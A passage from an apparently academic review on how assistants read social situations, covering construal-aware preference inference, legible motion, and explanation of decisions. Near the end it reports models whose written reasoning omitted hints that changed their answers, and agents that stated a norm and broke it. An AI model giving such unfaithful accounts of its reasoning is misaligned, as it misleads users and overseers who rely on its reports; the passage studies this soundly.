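To test whether people simply notice whatever lies near their path, the researchers designed other mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, they showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. Value-guided construal helped to predict the answers even alongside ten other predictors, including visual cues and simpler models of planning. Removing it from the statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

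The experiments show that people's attention is consistent with good construals, but Ho and colleagues leave open how people find them. This is puzzling because working out which details matter would seem to require considering them all. Mazes also contain a short list of obstacles, whereas nobody can give an assistant a complete list of what a user might consider or ignore before answering a supervisor.

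### When a choice looks like a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Standard versions assume that people plan with an accurate model of their surroundings, apart from some random error. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that this assumption can make a system infer the wrong values. If a pedestrian stands in a bike lane without noticing it, such a system might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

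Let *b* be the observed behaviour and *R* the person's rewards. The standard method calculates

P(*R* | *b*) ∝ P(*b* | *R*) × P(*R*)

and takes the real layout of the world for granted when it works out P(*b* | *R*). Rane and colleagues add the person's construal, *c*, as a second unknown:

P(*R*, *c* | *b*) ∝ P(*b* | *R*, *c*) × P(*R*, *c*)

The main example is a woman looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who ignores her construal will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

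An example with invented numbers shows how the joint method avoids this mistake. Suppose an observer sees her make three trips. On two, the bakery is behind the unlocked building and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, an open street leads to the bakery and she goes there. Assume she picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach it, and goes to the restaurant 95 per cent of the time when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

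| She prefers | She knows about the unlocked building | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

The standard method assumes that she knows about the building, so it compares only the two "yes" rows and puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 5 per cent. The joint method uses all four rows and, if they were equally likely beforehand, puts the probability at about 90 per cent. The probability is so high because hardly anything except a preference for the bakery explains her single trip there.

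Rane and colleagues ran a similar comparison with simulated people in three grids, where blocks stood for buildings and some of the people didn't notice the passages through them. In the hard case, the person reached their preferred goal in only one grid. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method identified the correct one. When the simulated people noticed the passages, the two methods performed about equally well.

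The researchers also showed the routes to 100 participants and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passages, and which goal the walker preferred. Between 98 and 99 per cent identified the preferred goal in the three easier cases, and 70 per cent did so in the hard one. Their preference judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's.

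Those correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once someone has suggested it, though 30 per cent still got the hard case wrong. It doesn't show how often people would think of the explanation themselves.

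An assistant could make the same mistake about its user. Suppose it has seen in the project calendar that the report is late, and the user answers the supervisor with "Sure, happy to!" The assistant might infer that the user doesn't care what the supervisor thinks, and write more casually from then on. But the user may have forgotten that the report was due.

### Whether values have to wait for concepts

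Rane and colleagues support their argument with an upper limit on the damage. It applies to the difference in performance between a system that models the construal and one that doesn't:

difference ≤ *γ* × *R*ₘₐₓ × *m* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, *m* measures how far the person's construal departs from reality, and *γ* is the discount rate, which is closer to 1 when future rewards count more. The limit is 90 × *R*ₘₐₓ × *m* when *γ* is 0.9, and 9,900 × *R*ₘₐₓ × *m* when *γ* is 0.99.

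These figures are upper limits and don't describe the typical case. At a *γ* of 0.9, total rewards can only range from −10 to +10 times *R*ₘₐₓ, so two systems can differ by at most 20 times *R*ₘₐₓ. When *m* is above about 0.22, the formula's limit is higher than this maximum, so it adds no information.

In *Concept Alignment*, a more philosophical paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend the claim from construals to concepts in general, arguing that people and AI systems need to understand the world through the same concepts before they can agree on values. For example, a young child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one may believe that the tall glass holds more. Until the child understands volume, an adult will find it hard to agree with them on how to share the juice fairly.

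Rane and colleagues also argue that fluent language doesn't prove that the concepts match. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or something stranger, and all of these fit whatever evidence the linguist collects. Rane and colleagues conclude that we should judge mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure rather than by performance in conversation. But Quine's argument applies to any evidence from behaviour, so it is also hard to establish that two people share a conceptual structure. In practice, an assistant and its user have to settle for readings that keep working as events unfold.

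The child lacks a concept, while the woman looking for coffee knows what an unlocked building is but hasn't noticed this one. The supervisor's message is more like the woman's case. The user and the assistant can both understand what a rebuke is and still disagree about whether one is coming, because only the user knows about the report.

"Prerequisite" is also too strong a word for what the simulations show. The standard method inferred the right preference in three of the four cases without modelling the construal. In the hard case, the successful method treated the passages as open while allowing for the possibility that the walker didn't know they were. To infer its user's values, an assistant needs a good estimate of the user's reading, but it doesn't have to fully agree with that reading.

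### Learning what someone tends to overlook

People often overlook the same kinds of thing repeatedly, so a system could try to learn the habit. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, attempt this with simulated drivers. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may ignore it. The method represents such tendencies by a set of weights, *λ*, and finds the weights that make the observed driving most probable:

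P(*b* | *λ*) = Σ P(*b* | *c*) × P(*c* | *λ*)

This has the same form as the prediction formula for the apology, with construals in place of readings. Each simulated driver picks a construal at the start and follows it to the end, as that formula assumes.

Drivers in a simple grid earned 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty, but it made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover each one's weights from 125 drives. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses so many points that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually pays attention to them, and the inclination hardly shows in the driving.

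Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignored ice. They allowed for the possibility that the driver enjoyed driving on ice between cones, made random errors or cared less about the future. The best version still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this example, no plausible set of preferences could account for behavior caused by failing to notice the ice.

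In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, the method needed at least twelve minutes of driving to estimate a driver's weights. The drivers were again simulated, and they followed the same model that the method used to analyse them. The results show that the calculation can work if people plan this way, but it has not yet been tested on human drivers. The method also took the drivers' rewards as known, whereas an assistant would have to estimate what the user wants and what they overlook at the same time. The assistant may also have far fewer decisions to learn from, since twelve minutes of driving contains many small ones and a user may write to the supervisor only twice a week.

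### Predictable and legible behaviour

A system can also make itself easier to read in two ways, which roboticists call predictability and legibility. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) reported experiments in which the two could conflict.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define predictable motion as what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. They compare the difference to handwriting, since people write predictably in a diary, where they fall back on habit, and legibly when someone else has to read it.

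Observers tend to expect efficient movement, so the predictability of a path *ξ* depends on its cost, C(*ξ*), such as its length:

Predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−C(*ξ*))

Legibility depends on the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, *G*\*, after seeing the path up to each time *t*. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score:

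Legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G*\* | *ξ* up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The function *f*(*t*) gives more weight to early moments, so a path scores higher if it reveals the goal sooner.

A robot hand might reach for the right-hand object of two that are close together. A straight reach is efficient, but at first it could be heading for either object. A reach that swings out to the right is longer but makes the goal clear early. The table uses invented probabilities at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

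| Path | Early | Middle | Late | Legibility | Cost | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.3 | 0.27 |

The curved path is more legible but less predictable. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a movement helped observers up to a point, beyond which it confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. Within limits, legibility seems to help people and robots work together. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues report that they collaborated more fluently when the robot planned its movements to express its intent. But a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people if it jerks or suddenly changes its route, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human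 Interaction* (2026) points out.

These studies concern movement, but the distinction also applies to drafts if we replace the robot's goal with the assistant's reading. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have read the supervisor's message either way. Under the rule above, an apology is nine times as likely if the assistant took the supervisor to be displeased, so seeing one should raise the user's probability for that reading from 0.5 to 0.9. "Ten o'clock works for me" may be equally likely under both readings, in which case the user learns nothing from it about how the assistant read the message, even if they predicted it word for word.

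Similarly, an assistant that writes soberly to every supervisor produces drafts that are predictable but not legible. The one-line note suggested earlier would make its reading of the situation legible, but three paragraphs on the supervisor's state of mind would probably have the same effect as the robot's exaggerated swing.

### How well people predict AI systems

People often judge what a colleague can do from a few examples, and they do the same with language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how well this works in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

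For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model called BERT learned to predict whether they would, given the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These patterns suit human colleagues better than language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical problem. People who saw its correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the other problem too.

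Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who tries both might use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics. If the second then gets equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will answer two-thirds of them correctly, while the weaker model will answer all its arithmetic questions correctly.

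To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. The score is higher when people are predicted to expect success where a model succeeds and failure where it fails. The columns show how sure a person would have to be before using the model, and misplaced trust affects the score more at higher thresholds.

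| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But at the strictest threshold, GPT-4 scored only 0.013 below Alpaca, a far weaker model, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also old now, and participants saw only one earlier answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds.

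Predicting whether a model will get an exam question right is also different from predicting how it will treat a supervisor. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the social case. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and it is mutual when both sides do this. In the study, 68 people each made burgers with an AI agent, powered by GPT-4o mini, in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. In some rounds the agent inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour, and in others it did not. The researchers also varied whether the person, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

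The agent's inferences about the person didn't significantly improve the team's performance, but people felt that they understood the agent better and that it understood them. They judged this more from its actions than from its messages, and tended to feel understood when it coordinated its movements with theirs. Teams in which both sides could send messages performed worse than the others, and most participants found that messages added to their workload.

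Conversation is difficult during a timed kitchen task, so the result is weak evidence about whether an assistant should ask questions before it drafts an email. The study also recorded how well people felt they understood the agent, which may differ from how well they could predict its next move. The survey of ChatGPT users in the previous section had the same limitation.

Zeng and colleagues' 2026 experiment with baskets offers some evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.2. People's accuracy fell from round to round, when it should have risen if they had been learning to anticipate the model's descriptions. In the roboticists' terms, a model that keeps changing its wording can be legible in a single description without being predictable over several rounds.

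None of these experiments varied whether the person and the system read a social situation the same way, so they can't show how much a shared reading improves prediction. In a direct test, people would see a message and predict an assistant's reply, and half of them would first learn how the assistant had read the message. If that half predicted no better than the others, the difficulty would be in predicting how the assistant acts on its reading, not in knowing how it read the message.

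### Shared mistakes and different rules

Two parties can predict each other well and both be wrong about the situation. Suppose the supervisor only wants to plan next month. The user tells the assistant about the late report, both put the chance that the supervisor is displeased at 0.75, and the assistant drafts the apology that the user expected. The apology will surprise only the supervisor, who has not been thinking about Friday. The user may take the assistant's agreement as confirmation, but the assistant got its main evidence from the user.

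The coffee example illustrates this with numbers. An observer who happens to share the woman's mistaken belief that the building is locked will compare only the two "no" rows of the table and put the probability that she prefers the bakery at 95 per cent. That is slightly better than the joint method's estimate, because the observer and the woman make the same mistake. The observer understands what she wants and can predict where she will go, but can't tell her how to reach the bakery. An assistant that shares all its user's mistakes would be in the same position.

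A shared reading also leaves the rule of action open. Suppose the assistant agrees that the chance of displeasure is 0.75, but thinks that employees should rarely apologise in writing. It apologises with probability 0.3 if it takes the supervisor to be displeased and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of an apology is then

0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25

which is almost exactly what it was for the assistant that knew nothing about Friday. A user who sees only the drafts can't tell whether the assistant has misread the message or has a different view of good manners. This is the same ambiguity that troubles inverse reinforcement learning, where a trip to the restaurant can reflect either a taste for fast food or a door that someone believed was locked.

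The remedies differ, so the user needs to know which problem they have. Telling the assistant about the report will correct a misreading but won't change its view of written apologies. To find out which problem it is, the user can tell the assistant that the supervisor is definitely displeased and ask for several drafts. An assistant that follows the user's rule will then apologise in about nine drafts out of ten, and one with the stricter rule in about three. The user could also ask the assistant to explain its draft, which is quicker but helps only if the explanation reflects how the assistant chose its words.

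## Explaining a decision by how the situation was read

A user who asks the assistant "Why did you write that?" usually expected a different reply. One user might have expected an apology and another something friendlier, so a single answer may not satisfy both, even if it is true.

### Why this and not that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. These publications suggest that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil".

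"Because she was hot" adequately answers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the person asking expected her to leave the door closed. If they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, the answer is inadequate, because being hot would explain that too. A good answer gives a cause that explains why she did what she did (the fact) rather than what the person expected (the foil).

Contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a picture shows a beetle and not a spider, one need only mention that the animal has six legs, although six legs alone don't make an animal a beetle. People expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and Miller adds that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the assistant said only that it had put the chance of a rebuke at 0.9, the user would still want to know why.

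Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people often ask about plain facts out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another critic, Ruben, thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well. Neither objection matters much here, since a user who questions a draft has usually been surprised by it.

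Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish several kinds of contrast, which an assistant could easily confuse. A user might ask why a draft to their supervisor is formal when yesterday's draft to a colleague was friendly, or when last week's draft to the same supervisor was friendly. The supervisor's rank could explain the first difference but not the second, because the rank hasn't changed since last week.

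According to Miller, people are good at working out an unstated foil from language and tone. A typed "Why?" gives an assistant few of these cues, but the assistant can ask what the user expected. The answer also shows which part of the assistant's reasoning the user doesn't follow.

The user has to be able to fit the explanation into their own reading of the situation. Suppose the user has forgotten that the report was due on Friday, and the assistant explains that a cheerful reply would look careless. That makes sense if the supervisor is about to rebuke the user, but the user thinks the supervisor wants to find a time to meet, and a cheerful reply to that wouldn't look careless. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil, the alternative that an explanation contrasts with the decision, should represent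 the person's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in it. Here, the gap is that the user has forgotten the deadline.

### Explaining by cue, meaning or norm

Suppose the assistant has seen the late report in the project calendar and drafts "Yes, ten o'clock works for me." It could explain this draft by citing a cue in the message, its reading of the situation, or a norm. The table shows which of two questions each explanation answers.

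| Explanation | Why not a cheerful reply? | Why not an apology? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue: "The message is curt and has no greeting." | Answers it in part, since curtness suggests displeasure | Doesn't answer it, since displeasure could also call for an apology |
| Meaning: "I took this to be about Friday's report, and you may face criticism." | Answers it | Doesn't answer it, for the same reason |
| Norm: "People in your office save explanations for the meeting." | Doesn't answer it | Answers it |

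The user can check the cue immediately by looking at the message. But the cue alone leaves out the context that made it significant, so it will not persuade a user who thinks the supervisor writes to everyone this way. An explanation by meaning gives the assistant's reading of the situation, so it is the most useful of the three for finding where that reading differs from the user's. If the user and the assistant already agree that the supervisor is displeased, only the norm explains why they favour different replies.

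Alongside their work on situation profiles, Kola and colleagues studied how 290 participants across two experiments judged explanations like these. Participants read about Alice, an imaginary user with a busy week, whose assistant recommended one of two meetings. In one pair, Alice could exchange updates with one colleague or help another solve a problem, and the assistant recommended helping.

One type of explanation used a feature of the situation: Alice is expected to help at that meeting, and such meetings usually take priority. The other used a psychological characteristic from DIAMONDS: the meeting involves more duty. Features such as roles and settings are more context than cues, so the study compares facts about a situation with its meaning. It had no separate explanations based on norms.

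In the first experiment, 100 participants each saw only one type of explanation or an irrelevant one, such as "because it is spring". They chose a meeting for Alice before they saw the assistant's advice, and in 73 per cent of cases they chose the one it recommended. In those cases, about 70 per cent of participants rated the explanation favourably, for example as complete, satisfying and likely to convince Alice, whether it was feature-based or characteristic-based. Ratings for these two types did not differ significantly, and participants strongly disliked the irrelevant explanations.

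When participants disagreed with the advice, they found the characteristic-based explanation convincing in 40 per cent of cases and the feature-based one in 21.6 per cent. This suggests that people may be more open to advice they disagree with if they are told how the situation was interpreted. But if disagreement was equally common in both groups, each percentage comes from fewer than 40 cases, and by a rough calculation a gap this large could be due to chance.

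In the second experiment, 190 participants compared the two types of explanation. They preferred characteristics when the meetings differed in duty, but strongly preferred features when the meetings differed in negativity. Kola and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations with a negative framing. People might therefore dislike the supervisor's message, since an honest explanation by meaning has to mention possible criticism. The study didn't test adversity, the characteristic that covers blame.

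Participants also gave their own reasons for choosing a meeting. When they mentioned a feature or a characteristic, they preferred an explanation of the other type in 43 per cent of cases. Kola and colleagues take this to mean that some users want reasons they hadn't thought of themselves. It could also mean that people's stated reasons have little to do with the explanations they like. In that case, if everyone preferred one type or the other, participants would choose the type they hadn't mentioned about half the time.

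The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and participants judged them on behalf of an imaginary person. The results show which reasons people find acceptable in a hypothetical case, but not whether an assistant could produce such reasons for its own decisions.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

An assistant could describe all its reasoning and still puzzle a user who starts from different beliefs. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. They propose that the system compare its model of the task with the user's, then find the smallest change to the user's model that would make the system's plan the best one in that model too.

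In symbols, let *π*\* be the system's plan, *M*ᴿ the system's model and *M*ᴴ the user's. The plan has the lowest possible cost in *M*ᴿ, but in *M*ᴴ some other plan looks cheaper. The system looks for an updated model *M̂* in which

C(*π*\*, *M̂*) = C\*(*M̂*)

where C(*π*\*, *M̂*) is the cost of the plan in the updated model and C\*(*M̂*) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. Of all the updates that achieve this, the system picks the one with the fewest changes to *M*ᴴ, and every change has to agree with its own model.

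The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm first. Their model lacks three facts that the robot's includes: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The shortest explanation gives only the first, which is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in their model.

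A short explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot. If this person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has left out a step, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, which must remain valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. In this case, it would include the effect of tucking the arm on the torso.

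The same method works for the supervisor's message. Suppose again that the user has forgotten about the report and puts the chance of a rebuke at 0.05, while the assistant puts it at 0.9. Two other things in the assistant's model are new to the user: the supervisor is busy after eleven, and the meeting room has changed. The assistant tries each change in turn, using the scores from the first section.

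| Change to the user's model | Chance of a rebuke | Cheerful reply | Sober reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Cheerful |
| The supervisor is busy after eleven | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Cheerful |
| The meeting room has changed | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Cheerful |
| Friday's report is late | 0.90 | −4.4 | 1.8 | Sober |

The explanation is therefore that Friday's report is still missing. The diary might explain why the assistant suggested ten o'clock, but it doesn't explain the tone.

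There may be more than one shortest explanation. If the supervisor had already asked twice about the report, mentioning that could change the user's mind just as well. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such explanations differently even when the explanations are equivalent in theory. An explanation that starts with the supervisor's questions may sound less like an accusation than one that starts with the user's lapse.

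Chakraborti and colleagues also describe an alternative to explaining, in which the system does what the user expects even though another plan would be better. This makes sense when choosing a greeting, but avoiding a question is a poor reason to send the cheerful reply when a rebuke is likely.

For simplicity, the method assumes that the system already has the user's model, in the same format as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the system can. In practice, an assistant has to guess what its user has forgotten. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later empirical study with the same main title, adds that even a system with a model of the user may struggle to use it well, because people's implicit preferences and ways of thinking are hard to capture. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still keeps the basic definition of an explanation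 as an update that makes the system's best plan the best one in the user's model.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a different approach, in which the user asks a contrastive question by adding a constraint. The user might say, "Write it with an apology," and compare the new draft with the original. The assistant doesn't need to know in advance what the user believes, but the user has to work out what to ask for. Someone who has forgotten about the report may never think of an apology.

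### When the user corrects the system

In Chakraborti's method, every change brings the user's model closer to the system's. But in the original version of the example, the assistant lacks information about the deadline, so an explanation that persuaded the user to accept its reading would make things worse. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the user to negotiate a change to the system's model, but they leave the method to others.

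Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (2025), designed a dialogue to resolve disagreements between a user and an agent that recommends activities such as exercise. If a user replies, "I don't want to go running because it is raining," the agent may have failed to notice the rain, or it may not know that this user prefers not to run in the rain or never does. The agent has to identify the cause before it can make the right correction.

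The agent keeps what it treats as certain separate from what it assumes. Its assumptions come from rules such as "If it isn't raining, and nothing suggests otherwise, recommend a run." When several recommendations are possible, it chooses between them using the user's preferences. The dialogue leads the user through this reasoning:

1. The agent states its recommendation, the goal and the relevant circumstances, and the user picks out what is wrong.
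2. If the agent had treated that point as certain, it shows the facts behind it and the user removes the wrong ones.
3. If the point was an assumption, the agent asks what it should have concluded instead.
4. If it had considered that conclusion and rejected it, it shows the preferences that decided the matter, and the user can change them.
5. If no rule leads to that conclusion, it asks when the conclusion should apply and adds a rule.
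6. If a rule exists but didn't apply, it shows what prevented it, such as a missing fact, and the user can supply the fact or question the agent's reasoning further.

In the case of the supervisor's message, the agent might say that it suggested a cheerful reply because the supervisor wants to find a time to meet. The user marks that reading as wrong and chooses "a rebuke" instead. The agent has a rule that a summons may be a rebuke when work is overdue, but it has no record of any overdue work. It tells the user so, the user adds that a report is late, and the agent drafts a new reply.

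If the user had objected that nobody uses exclamation marks with this supervisor, the agent would have needed a new preference but could have kept its reading of the situation. The user and agent can therefore use the dialogue to tell whether the agent misread the situation or they disagree about manners.

A correction can also be too broad. The report will be late for only a few days, so an agent would be wrong to take every later message from the supervisor as a rebuke. Wolff and colleagues recognise the need to distinguish permanent changes from temporary exceptions, and to protect some of the agent's knowledge from users' changes, but leave both to future work. They haven't yet tested the dialogue with users, who may find six steps too many for a two-line email.

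Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, propose something similar for people who analyse data with language models. The user would say which part of the reasoning is at fault instead of clicking "thumbs down". The fault could be a wrong assumption, incomplete information, a missing consequence or a point of view the user doesn't share. In the example of the cheerful draft, "You assumed that nothing was outstanding" would help the assistant much more than a general rejection. This is also a design without experimental results.

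### A game with corrections in both directions

An earlier paper, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), did test explanation and correction together. In a browser game, 135 people each commanded three simulated robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the player knew how much each goal mattered. In each round the scouts proposed moves, and the player accepted or rejected them.

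The scouts inferred the player's priorities from these answers. They assumed that accepted proposals fitted the priorities better than rejected ones, and that the player was choosing answers to teach the scouts. One group of players saw only the proposals. A second group also saw a brief reason for each proposal. The third saw a fuller account of each proposal's gains and drawbacks, and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing.

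Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's *τ* to measure how well the scouts ranked the goals. A perfect ranking has a *τ* of 1, and an unrelated one has a *τ* of about 0. At the end, *τ* was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If we ignore ties, the share of pairs of goals in the right order is (1 + *τ*)/2, which gives about 60, 70 and 75 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the scouts' understanding was still far from complete.

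All the scouts used the same learning method, so the improvement must have come from the players' answers. Players who knew why the scouts had made a proposal gave more useful feedback. An assistant that says how it interpreted the supervisor's message might also get more useful feedback.

The players also estimated the scouts' priorities. Without explanations, these estimates were no better at the end than at the beginning, so watching the scouts' behaviour wasn't enough. Full explanations helped the players understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but didn't significantly improve what the scouts learned. This may be because players could answer three proposals in only eight ways, which left little room to express a finer understanding.

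Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The game also involved priorities among fixed goals, not the meaning of what someone had said. The study supports the general idea that explanations can improve understanding in both directions, but it can't show how well they would work with a supervisor's email.

### Explaining without words

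The scouts explained themselves in text, but a robot can also use its gaze, gestures and movements. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on how robots and virtual agents make their workings understandable. A robot can point at an object that matters to its decision, or look at something that confuses it while asking for help. One group of researchers used coloured lights to show a robot's internal state.

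Most studies found that explanations increased people's trust and reduced mistakes. The effect on speed was mixed, perhaps because people need time to take in the extra information. The few studies that compared different cues often found no significant difference between them, so there is little evidence that a glance is a better explanation than a sentence.

A glance can show what a robot is attending to, but it can't easily convey a reason such as "I left out the apology because people in your office explain themselves in person." A glance is also as ambiguous as any other social cue.

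### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The main objection to all these explanations is that a plausible reason may not be what caused the decision. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. "People in your office save explanations for the meeting" may be an excellent justification for a draft without an apology, even if the assistant left it out only because the user asked for something short.

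People may not notice the difference between a plausible explanation and an accurate one. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, in which people fit surprising information into frameworks they already have and look for an explanation good enough to let them carry on. Kaur and colleagues conclude that someone with a plausible explanation is unlikely to search for the accurate one. They also cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's output whether or not it was correct.

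Designers who want to win trust may have a reason to take advantage of this because, as Miller points out, a convincing explanation may serve that aim better than the one most likely to be true. High ratings like those in Kola's study are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. Wolff and colleagues aim to help users scrutinise the agent rather than to persuade them.

How serious the problem is depends on how the system works. Wolff's agent reaches its recommendations by formal logic, and its explanations come from the same proofs. A language model that explains a finished draft writes new text. It could write the same explanation for someone else's draft, so an explanation that fits the draft is weak evidence of how the draft was produced.

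Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leave out what influenced them. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from social judgements, but deferring to a professor is somewhat like deferring to a user who is sure that the supervisor is a bully.

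AgentVISS and the work on hidden norms by Wynn and colleagues come closer to social judgement, although neither was designed to test stated reasons. In AgentVISS, models did better when they described expressions first, which suggests that what a model writes before it acts can influence what it does. This influence isn't guaranteed, because some agents in Wynn and colleagues' work wrote down the true norm and still broke it. An assistant's stated reading of a situation is therefore probably more informative if it comes before the draft than after it, but even then it may not be the real reason for what the assistant wrote.

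A direct test is to remove the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. If the assistant says it wrote a sober reply because of the late report, someone can remove the report from the assistant's information and ask for new drafts. This test follows a common definition of a cause, which Miller traces to Hume, as something without which the effect would not have happened.

The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the late report and the curt wording each raised the chance that the supervisor was displeased. The table uses the figures from that calculation and the first section's rule that a sober reply is better when the chance of displeasure is above one in eight. A neutral message is one that a displeased supervisor and a busy one are equally likely to send.

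| Report | Wording | Chance of displeasure | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Curt | 0.75 | Sober |
| On time | Curt | 0.18 | Sober |
| Late | Neutral | 0.60 | Sober |
| On time | Neutral | 0.10 | Cheerful |

The reply stays sober when a tester removes only the late report or only the curtness, and it changes only when both are gone. Removing possible causes one at a time would therefore seem to show that neither mattered, so a tester has to remove them together as well.

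Another test changes the stated reading. The assistant writes "This is probably a rebuke," and before it drafts the reply, the tester replaces that sentence with "This is probably routine." If the drafts stay just as sober, the written reading had no influence on them. If they become cheerful, it had some influence, though the explanation may still leave out others.

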